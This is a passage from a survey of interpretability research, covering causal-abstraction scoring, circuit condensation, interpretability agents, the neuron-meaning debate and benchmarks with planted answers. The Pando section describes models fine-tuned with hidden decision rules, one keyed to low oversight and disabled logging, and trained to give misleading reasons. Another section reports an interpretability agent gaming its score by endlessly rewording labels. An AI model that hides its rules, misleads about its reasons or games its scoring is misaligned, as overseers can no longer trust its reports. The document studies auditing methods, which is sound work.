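DAS had the highest average for each of these variables. This is expected, because it builds its directions to fit the proposed algorithm, while the other methods can only select from existing directions. Sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons on most tasks, which is less expected because people use them to find meaningful units.

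A high score can be easy to get. In the best layer, swapping the whole activation transferred the letter of the right choice 100% of the time, because a late activation contains little else that affects the output. The test for continents is stricter because it requires both dependence and invariance. Half the questions ask about the continent and half about something else, such as the country. The swap must change the answers about the continent without changing the others, and swapping the whole activation fails to do this.

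No method found the carry convincingly. In Gemma-2 2B the results were no better than chance, and in Llama they were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture. Non-linear maps could test the second possibility, but sufficiently flexible ones can match a model to almost any algorithm.

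### When no single algorithm fits

Intermediate scores are common and hard to interpret. An IIA of 70% might mean that the algorithm is nearly right, that it is right for 70% of inputs, or that it is misleading.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* examines the second possibility, using GPT-2 Small models trained to perfect accuracy on toy tasks. In the model that adds three numbers, DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum fitted to some degree, but none fitted well. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because the model can attend to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third.

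One hypothesis fitted perfectly in all twelve layers. It has a single inner variable, the complete sum, which it copies to the output. The researchers call this the trivial model, because it is always accurate and explains nothing about how the network gets its answer.

They therefore let different inputs have different algorithms, and assign any input that no algorithm explains well to the trivial model. The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that the trivial model doesn't have to cover:

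strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

To build the combination, they first test each candidate algorithm on swaps between every pair of inputs, about a million in the addition task. For each algorithm, they then select the largest set of inputs they can find for which IIA on swaps within the set stays above a chosen level. They assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm and repeat the selection with the other algorithms on the remaining inputs.

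The second toy task was to evaluate logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA threshold of 100%, single algorithms explained at most half the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every algorithm explained all the inputs by itself, so combining them did not help. Researchers can thus choose between a precise account of some inputs and a looser account of all of them, and can measure the tradeoff.

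The weakness is that the search assigns inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeed. If the resulting groups follow no pattern, the hypothesis has to list their members, and a yes-or-no list for 64 inputs can take 64 bits. An explanation with that many exceptions does badly on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's simplicity measures. A group that people could describe in advance, such as all the sums whose first number is small, would be much better evidence that the network switches methods. The accuracy level also applies only to swaps within a group, so it doesn't measure what happens when activations are swapped between groups.

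### Retraining a network to shrink its circuit

All these searches take the network as it is. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, changes the network instead, so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. The method adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections with averaged gradients.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30%.
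3. Train the adapter until the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's predictions as closely as it can.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task drops by no more than five percentage points and the model predicts other text at most 5% worse. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half the size.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to about four billion parameters. Depending on the model, the search began with between 2,041 and 43,993 connections and ended with between 3 and 1,976. (GPT-2 Small has 2,041 here and 32,000 in the ACDC study because Senthil Kumar gives all the heads in a layer one shared input, so circuit sizes from different papers aren't directly comparable.)

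In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the circuit was smaller than the one of comparable accuracy that averaged gradients found in the unchanged model. The average reduction was 8.1 times. Circuits for the name task and for repeating earlier text were about 18 times smaller, while those for completing Python documentation were only 2.7 times smaller. Most of the reduction came from retraining, since the same search with the adapter switched off found circuits 7.4 times larger on average.

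Some circuits are small enough to test every subset of their connections. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 of 96 runs that ended with at most 13 connections, and so at most 8,192 subsets. Eleven of these circuits contained no smaller circuit that worked, and most of the rest had one to three unnecessary connections. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough. The same test is impractical in an unchanged model, where the smallest comparable circuit for these runs had 68 connections. Testing all its subsets at a thousand per second would take over nine billion years.

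Testing pairs of connections was also much cheaper, and it found joint effects in every circuit examined, including those with only three connections.

The worst-case results on finding the smallest circuit still apply, because these checks cover only subsets of the circuit the search had already selected. A different circuit of the same size could exist elsewhere in the network. The number of connections also does not measure what happens inside the remaining components, where the adapter may have added complexity.

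### Whether the small circuit describes the original network

Training the adapter to match the original model's predictions constrains the retrained model's outputs, but not the computation that produces them. Several comparisons suggest that the retrained model keeps much of the original computation. The condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples in the median run. In 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could compare the two, it also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an equally small circuit from the unchanged weights.

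In the median run, the larger circuit found in the unchanged model also contained every connection of the condensed one, compared with 8% of the connections in a random set of the same size. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both searches rank connections with averaged gradients and would tend to favour the same ones even if the computation had changed.

The name task in GPT-2 Small allows a more direct check against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in their circuit. The search without retraining found 25 of the 26, along with 36 others. The condensed circuit is therefore easier to read but less complete, and it lacks three of the eight backup heads.

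Senthil Kumar also swapped the variable that, according to Wang and colleagues, certain heads use to suppress the repeated name. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for a circuit from the unchanged model, and 64.5% for the unchanged model as a whole. The retrained, condensed circuit therefore follows the published algorithm more closely than the original network does, so a researcher who studied only that circuit would overestimate how well the algorithm explains GPT-2 Small.

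The condensed circuit is best treated as a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers can then test with swaps in that network. It probably wouldn't be sufficient by itself in the original network, since the circuits found with fixed weights were much larger. This problem largely disappears if researchers use the retrained model in place of the original, because the circuit then describes the model in use. However, the retrained model was typically 9% worse at predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia.

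## Agents tested on ordinary trained models

A circuit search produces a list of heads, neurons or connections, but someone still has to work out what each one does. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for GPT-2 Small. Interpretability agents can take over this work. Three recent trials compared such agents with one-shot systems on ordinary trained models. Nobody knows the complete correct explanation of these models, so the agents' accuracy is hard to judge.

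### The agent loop

In earlier automated systems, researchers collected texts that strongly activated a neuron, and a language model described in a single pass what those texts had in common. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studied vision models and also chose the experiments. It could create or edit an image, observe how a neuron responded, and revise its hypothesis about what the neuron detects. Haklay and colleagues credit this work with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and learn from the results, as a human researcher would.

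Agents for language models go through a similar cycle:

1. Read the results of the previous experiments.
2. State several rival hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose experiments that should tell the rivals apart, and run them.
4. Drop or revise the hypotheses that predicted the results badly.
5. Stop when one hypothesis holds up or the budget runs out, and write the explanation.

An agent can run fewer experiments in the third step by choosing inputs that separate the rivals, as the source (4, 6, 9) did in the adding network. A one-shot system can only use results that somebody chose in advance. But the loop needs many calls to a language model instead of one.

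### Measuring efficiency

One way to compare two systems is to give them the same budget and see which is more accurate. Another is to divide cost by accuracy. If a system spends c on an average explanation and a share a of its explanations are correct, each correct explanation costs

c / a.

The cost can be in experiments, tokens, money or computing time, and the ranking may depend on which of these the researcher counts.

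This ratio strongly favours cheap systems. Suppose an agent costs 34 times as much as a one-shot system, as it did in one of the trials. Its accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it can have the lower cost per correct explanation only if the one-shot system is right less than 3% of the time. But a researcher who can't tell the correct explanations from the wrong ones may gladly pay for a higher share of correct ones. For that purpose, the more useful figure is the cost of each *additional* correct explanation:

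(c₂ − c₁) / (a₂ − a₁),

where 2 stands for the agent and 1 for the one-shot system. If the agent costs $0.30 more and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, each additional correct explanation costs $3. If accuracy doesn't rise, the extra money buys nothing.

Both formulas require someone to mark explanations as right or wrong. The three trials marked them differently, and the choice of marking method affected their results at least as much as the agents did.

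### Explaining six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it circuits that human researchers had already found and explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
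| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent studied one component at a time, starting with 20 prompts for the task and some ready-made results for ten of them. It could then look up where a head attends, list the position of each token, patch activations between prompts, including prompts it had written, and apply the *logit lens*, which shows the words a component's output would favour. In each round it stated three to five hypotheses and gave a reason for every experiment. Its instructions required patching. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, and made 6,382 calls in total.

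Many of the agent's experiments tested whether a pattern held outside the supplied prompts. In the name task, those prompts always describe one person giving something to another. The agent tried sentences in which people talk instead of giving, sentences in which both people act, and sentences about a company and its client. These tests could show whether a head responds to the idea of giving or to the grammatical roles of the names.

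Once all the components had descriptions, Claude Opus 4.1 grouped them by function, using the descriptions and the evidence the agent had cited. It ran no further experiments.

The one-shot system used the same language model. It received results from all the tools on ten prompts and explained each component in one pass. Patching used values from randomly chosen prompts in the same task.

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged each explanation by choosing which of the circuit's published descriptions matched it. Haklay and colleagues measured how often the match was correct, separately for single components and for groups, and how closely the groups agreed with the experts' groups. The agent and the one-shot system did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the experts.

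This way of judging may hide differences between the two systems. The task about years has only two groups, so picking at random would give the right description half the time. A vague explanation also gets full credit if it is closer to the right description than to the others, so the score would often stay the same even if the agent's extra experiments made its explanations more precise.

The agent was also given the circuit, so causal relevance had already ruled out all but 18 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads before the agent ran any experiments. At 14.2 calls per head, those 18 take about 260 calls, and all 144 would take about 2,000. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the circuit's heads take about 900 calls and the full set would take about 14,500. An agent without the circuit would also have to recognise heads that play no part in the task, which this trial did not test.

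Studying each head separately avoids searching the 10¹⁴ joint role assignments. But without a further check, the roles found may violate required relations between the heads, such as the order in which they must act.

### Recall, guessing and disputed labels

The equal scores don't prove the agent's experiments were useless, because either system could have got answers in other ways. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name task without giving it any results, it listed heads of the published circuit by layer and number, with their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

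Claude's prior knowledge of the circuit would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most explanations avoided the published terms, although one of the one-shot system's explanations used "name mover", a term coined by Wang and colleagues. Neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly, even though both used Claude.

A language model may also guess well without having memorised anything. Claude didn't say it knew the published findings for the task about objects in boxes, but it proposed an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have explained only a few simple behaviours in detail, and a head can plausibly play only a few roles in each. Good guesses help both systems, so better experiments make less difference.

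The published answers may be wrong too. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from a large collection of text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. In the task about boxes, both systems found several heads that didn't consistently match their published descriptions. The agent may therefore have been right where the judge marked it wrong. However, the check on head 2.6 used general text, and a head can behave more consistently on the sentences of one task.

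To separate recall from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the name task. Each result became

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled,

with α running from 0 (untouched) to 1 (completely shuffled). Both systems did nearly as well as before up to α = 0.7, then became much worse. A system that was only reciting the published circuit should have done equally well at every level, so recall can't be the whole story.

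The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because it could reflect memory, but the true pattern might also have been visible through the noise. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the repeated name. At α = 0.7, that name keeps about 27%, while 63% moves to some other word. The false peak is larger in any one result, but it lands on a different word each time, while the true peak stays on the repeated name. A system that compares several prompts could still find the true peak.

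The drop above 0.7 also doesn't measure how much the systems relied on memory when the data was good. Shuffled results still give a language model misleading evidence, which it may rely on instead of what it remembers. Withholding the results would give a clearer estimate of how much recall and guessing contribute.

### Grading a grouping without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, giving each one's weights to the other should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (its KQ circuit) and the weights that determine what it passes on (its OV circuit). The distance between two heads is

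d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far a swap moved the predicted probabilities of the next token. They averaged over 40 examples of each task.

A standard measure called the *silhouette* then grades the grouping. For each head it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the head's average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is positive if the head is closer to its own group, and the score for the whole grouping is the average over heads. The table gives the average over runs for each system, with the best run in brackets.

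| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The agent averaged higher on both name tasks and the one-shot system averaged higher on the other three, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation in scores between runs. So the agent has no clear advantage on this independent measure either. Both systems did much better than random grouping on four tasks but were far behind the experts on the largest circuit, the 64 heads for the task about boxes.

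For GPT-2 Small's name task, groupings that scored well on swaps also tended to agree with the experts' groupings (a rank correlation of 0.74). For Pythia-160M, the two were almost unrelated (0.03). Inaccurate expert labels could be the reason, since the disputed head 2.6 belongs to the Pythia circuit, but the swap measure might equally be flawed.

A researcher could run a system several times and use this score to pick the most coherent grouping. On acronyms, the best run of either system scored 0.30, while the average was near zero. But the score doesn't measure the written explanations, so a system could group the right heads and still be wrong about what they do.

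### Refining labels over several rounds

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a clearer gain from repeated testing. Its agent explains features that sparse autoencoders extract from Google's Gemma-2 models. Each explanation is a short label for the kind of text that activates the feature. These labels are easier to test than explanations of attention heads, because the agent can write new texts and check whether they activate the feature.

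For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the hypothesis in seven ways, including whether a language model can use the label to pick out the activating texts and how far apart the two sets of activations are. The agent ranks the hypotheses on each score, averages the ranks, and writes a new version aimed at improving the weakest scores. It can also amplify or suppress a feature to see whether the model's output changes, but by default this causal test doesn't count towards the ranking.

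For one feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. The refined labels added that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, the agent found that coding and equations fitted about as well as medical research, so it reported both meanings.

Across all the features, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often the one-shot label ranked first and how often one of up to four refined labels did:

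| Language model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These figures are weaker evidence for refinement than they appear, because each original label is compared with four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are within sampling error of 80%, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it.

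But the five scores probably aren't independent. Each refined label tends to reword an earlier one, so the four refined labels may do well or badly together. If they always scored alike, a refined label would beat the original only 50% of the time by chance. The win rate expected by chance is therefore somewhere between 50% and 80%. The stronger models may well have improved their labels, but these win rates aren't enough to show it. Comparing only the final label with the original would avoid the problem.

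The scores also appear noisy. Two of the refined labels for the French feature have nearly the same wording, yet the texts meant to activate the feature did so much more strongly than the controls in one label's test and slightly less strongly than the controls in the other's. Most of that gap must come from which test texts the agent happened to write.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured calls, tokens, time and cost on 26 features with GPT-4o mini. A one-shot label took one call, 727 tokens and about 7 seconds, and cost $0.0002. Refinement took 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and nearly three minutes, and cost $0.0061. They estimate that even an expensive model would cost less than $0.13 per feature. This estimate may be too low, since the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of what they measured.

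Labelling is only part of the work, because someone first has to choose which features to label. A second part of the system compares activations between groups of texts, such as Spanish and other languages, and picks features that are more active in one group. For five language families it found 8,353 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 69. In a transformer that other researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights, this part of the system found two of the four neurons that people had identified by hand as involved in closing quotation marks. It took under two minutes, while the manual analysis had taken about a day.

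One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks. The search finds components by their differences between groups, so it cannot find one that responds the same way in both. It also selects features by what they respond to, and a feature may respond to Spanish without affecting the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Unlike the circuits in the trial by Haklay and colleagues, these candidates have not passed a test of causal relevance.

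### When the score rewards the wrong explanation

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to correct known failures of one-shot labelling. Their baseline was Delphi, a widely used labelling tool from the research group EleutherAI. They manually checked its labels for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 unsatisfactory. Seven of these were too broad or too narrow, seven did not reflect that the feature was about the model's next word rather than the text so far, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

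The agent had a tool for each kind of failure. It could write texts to confirm or refute a hypothesis, look at weak activations as well as strong ones, see which words a feature promotes, and amplify the feature while the model wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, both produced and scored the labels. The table shows the results for 27 features. *Detection* measures whether the scorer can use a label to tell which sentences activate the feature, and *fuzzing* is the same test for single tokens.

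| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The agent and Delphi each had the highest-scoring label for 13 features, and the experts for one. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scoring penalises careful labels, so this result doesn't mean the experts' labels were worse. Delphi described one feature as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra qualifications made the label harder for the scorer to apply.

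For another feature, the human label described the model as about to write something related to applications. It scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features are of this kind, and that every automated method they tried explained them wrongly. Detection and fuzzing test only what activates a feature, so correctly describing its effect on the output does not raise a label's score. The judgment that the human labels were better depends largely on the team's own criteria and manual checks, and independent assessors could disagree.

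The agent learned little from some tools because it was working towards the same scores. It rarely used the tool that amplifies a feature, since the results didn't improve detection. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points. In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It also tended to lose track of early findings, so Parkhamchuk and Payne added a tool for saving notes, which helped.

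Some features may not have a good one-sentence label. The best label averaged 91.6% accuracy when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's activation, but 76.7% when no token accounted for as much as a tenth. More experiments can't raise accuracy much if the feature has no clear boundary.

| | Haklay and colleagues | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
|---|---|---|---|
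| Target | Components of six published circuits | Features of Gemma-2 models | 27 features of Gemma-2-2B |
| Baseline | One-shot system with results from the same tools | One-shot label by the same language model | Delphi (one-shot) and human experts |
| Measure | Match with published explanations | Average rank on seven scores | Average of three scores |
| Agent's result | About equal to the baseline (plotted, no figures printed) | A refined label first for 64–83% of features | 81.6% |
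| Baseline's result | About equal to the agent | One-shot label first for 17–37% | Delphi 83.8%, experts 67.6% |
| Agent's cost per explanation | 14.2 tool calls in 4.5 rounds; money not reported | 13 model calls, 16,867 tokens, $0.0061 | $0.39–$1.70; 60,000–350,000 tokens in long runs |
| Baseline's cost | Not reported | 1 model call, 727 tokens, $0.0002 | Not reported |

One of the two trials on features cost at least 60 times as much as the other, partly because they used different language models and ran the agent for different lengths of time. Neither trial had a reliable count of correct explanations, so the cost per correct explanation can't be calculated.

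A comparison at equal compute would let the one-shot system use as much as the agent, for instance by writing many labels and keeping the best. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested something close to this with a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result. It scored higher than both Delphi and the agent. They reasonably saw this as another way of gaming the score, but it also means that the agent's reasoning wasn't what produced high scores. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's "refined label first" figures partly reflect the same advantage, because they take the best of several attempts.

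### Whether each neuron has one main meaning

If individual neurons had simple meanings, agents would have far fewer hypotheses to test. Many researchers gave up on neurons because a single one often responds to several apparently unrelated things (*polysemanticity*), and turned to sparse autoencoders to extract cleaner features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that this switch had been a mistake.

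Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as one pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's meaning branches out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

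This would narrow the search to a finite number of locations, unlike directions in activation space, and reduce the number of possible meanings to consider. If an agent has 1,000 candidate meanings, it has 1,000 hypotheses for a neuron with one meaning and 499,500 for a neuron with two unrelated meanings. For 12 neurons together, the totals are 10³⁶ and about 2 × 10⁶⁸. An agent could also stop sooner, because it wouldn't need to look for a second, unrelated meaning after finding one that fitted.

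Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Only about 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable in his 2023 project at OpenAI, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages aren't comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison from GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The increase from 1.7% to 70% still reflects both better tools and a different standard for success.

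IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought its standard for a single meaning was too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. If vaguer descriptions are allowed, more neurons will have one, but each description will rule out less.

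Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling neurons one at a time would miss such combinations. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. At the $0.0061 per feature that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando paid, labelling every neuron would cost about $1,900 and studying every pair nearly $290 million.

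Two follow-up studies support parts of Cammarata's view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to his, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use agents to describe neurons and conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

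One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B, adds the name "John" when the answer is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of the Gospel of John. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Parkhamchuk and Payne had the same problem with features about the next word. An agent that only studies what activates a neuron may conclude that the neuron has two unrelated meanings when it has one simple effect. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a readable neuron is only a small part of most explanations.

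The number of neurons involved in a prediction also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model, so inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The study counted how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, an agent explaining a single prediction would have to account for about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

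## Agents tested on networks with a planted answer

Nobody could calculate a cost per correct explanation from the trials on ordinary models, because nobody knew for certain which explanations were correct. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building the answer into a network before an agent studies it. They can then mark every explanation against the same answer and give every agent the same budget. If they generate a new answer for each network, an agent can't have read it in a published paper, as Claude Opus 4.1 may have done with the circuit for the name task.

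A planted answer may cover only part of an explanation. Experimenters who train a network to follow a rule know what the network does, but training determines which components carry out the rule. Experimenters know both the algorithm and its location only when they set the weights directly.

### Functions that imitate neurons

Researchers at MIT released FIND ("function interpretation and description"), an early benchmark of this kind, in 2023. It contains functions that resemble parts of trained networks, according to *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that built it. Some functions do arithmetic, some transform strings of text, and some are synthetic neurons that respond to one concept.

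The agent chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. For a synthetic neuron that responds to ground transportation, it might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice that "car" produces the highest response, and then test planes and boats. In the article's example, it concludes that the neuron responds to road transportation but not to air or sea travel. The test results fit both this description and the true one, which the agent could have told apart by trying "train".

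The FIND agents did better than earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half the functions accurately. They often got the main behaviour right but missed details where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because they had tried too few inputs there. Accuracy rose significantly when the search started with relevant inputs.

Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so the failure rate is mainly of historical interest. FIND also tests only part of explaining a network, because its functions have no attention heads or layers to examine and an agent can succeed without finding any components.

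### Hidden rules in 720 language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted rules in real language models to test tools that look inside a model. They were worried about what they call the elicitation confounder, in which a tool may seem to have uncovered a hidden rule that a few examples, or a direct question to the model, would have revealed anyway.

Each planted rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of ten named fields. Five of the ten fields have two possible values and five are numbers. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on fields such as its brand, colour and price. In another, it decides whether a situation violates a safety policy, and the rule might give "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70.

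Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that followed it in more than 95% of validation cases. They also controlled how the models explained themselves:

- Some models learned only to give decisions.
- Some learned to add a faithful reason, which named the right fields and cut-offs.
- Some learned to add a misleading reason, which cited only fields that the rule ignores.

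With 20 models for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios and three kinds of explanation, there were 720 in total.

GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the network's decisions, and usually one tool's output on the same inputs. It wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of those 90 on which GPT-4.1's prediction matched the network's decision. Since the examples and instructions were the same for every tool, differences in accuracy should come from the tools' outputs.

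Zhong and colleagues call these systems agents, but they don't choose experiments, so they are closer to the one-shot systems in the earlier trials. Pando mainly compares tools, not strategies for using them.

The paper also proves a limit on what any tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D the ten examples, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. I is the information that W provides about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If a tool only repeats what the examples and the explanation already reveal, I is zero and the tool cannot help. Otherwise the limit rules out little, since a gain of five percentage points requires only 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) per prediction. The limit also assumes the best possible use of the tool, which GPT-5.1 may not achieve.

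### Which tools helped

Two of the tools estimate how much each field matters. One takes the gradient of the margin between "yes" and "no" with respect to the field's tokens. The other, *relevance patching*, replaces the plain gradient with special rules for passing scores backwards through the network's layers. *Circuit tracing* maps the internal features that contributed to a decision. The table shows accuracy on the held-out inputs.

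| Supplied with the ten examples | No explanation | Misleading explanation | Faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% |

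Asking the model worked best when it had learned to answer faithfully, and lowered accuracy on balance when it had learned to mislead. In the other two conditions, gradients added just under three points of accuracy and relevance patching added about four or five. The last three tools never added more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes lowered accuracy.

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points at 90% confidence, so the advantage of plain gradients is modest, though it appeared in all three scenarios. The lead of relevance patching over plain gradients is less certain. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on cars described as a list of labelled values, without explanations, gradients scored 77.9% and relevance patching 76.8%.

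The tools that need less compute also did better here. A gradient needs no training, while sparse autoencoders and the similar networks used for circuit tracing must first be trained on many activations. Those in Pando were trained before Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the models, so they may lack features for the new rules. Autoencoders trained afterwards might have done better, but an auditor would have to train new ones for every fine-tuned model.

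Inspecting a model's internals can also replace some experiments. With three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were absent or misleading. Its lead shrank with more examples, so it is most useful when only a few queries are practical.

### Finding the fields without finding the rule

Accuracy understates how much the tools revealed about which fields a rule uses. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score,

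F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the named fields that belong to the rule, and R the share of the rule's fields that the system named. These are the results for models without explanations:

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, relevance patching | F1, examples only | F1, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
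| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

With four fields in the rule, relevance patching raised F1 by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than 4, because knowing the fields leaves most of the rule undetermined. If each field has a single fixed cut-off, a tree with four fields has 16 end points, and there are 12,870 ways to label half of them "yes". There are also 210 ways to choose the four fields, for a total of about 2.7 million rules. Identifying the right fields still leaves 12,870 rules, more than the 1,024 that ten yes-or-no decisions can tell apart. With one field there are only 20 candidates, and the examples alone are nearly enough to identify the rule.

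Circuit searches based on causal relevance have the same limitation.

When four of the ten fields are relevant, a system that always named all ten would get an F1 score of 57%, the same as relevance patching. That score alone therefore doesn't prove that relevance patching separated relevant fields from irrelevant ones.

### Whether the useful tools detect causal relevance

The tools' own scores provide more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues examined what made a tool's score high or low for each of the five two-valued fields in the car scenario. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each fact explained, with each column adding to the one before.

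| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
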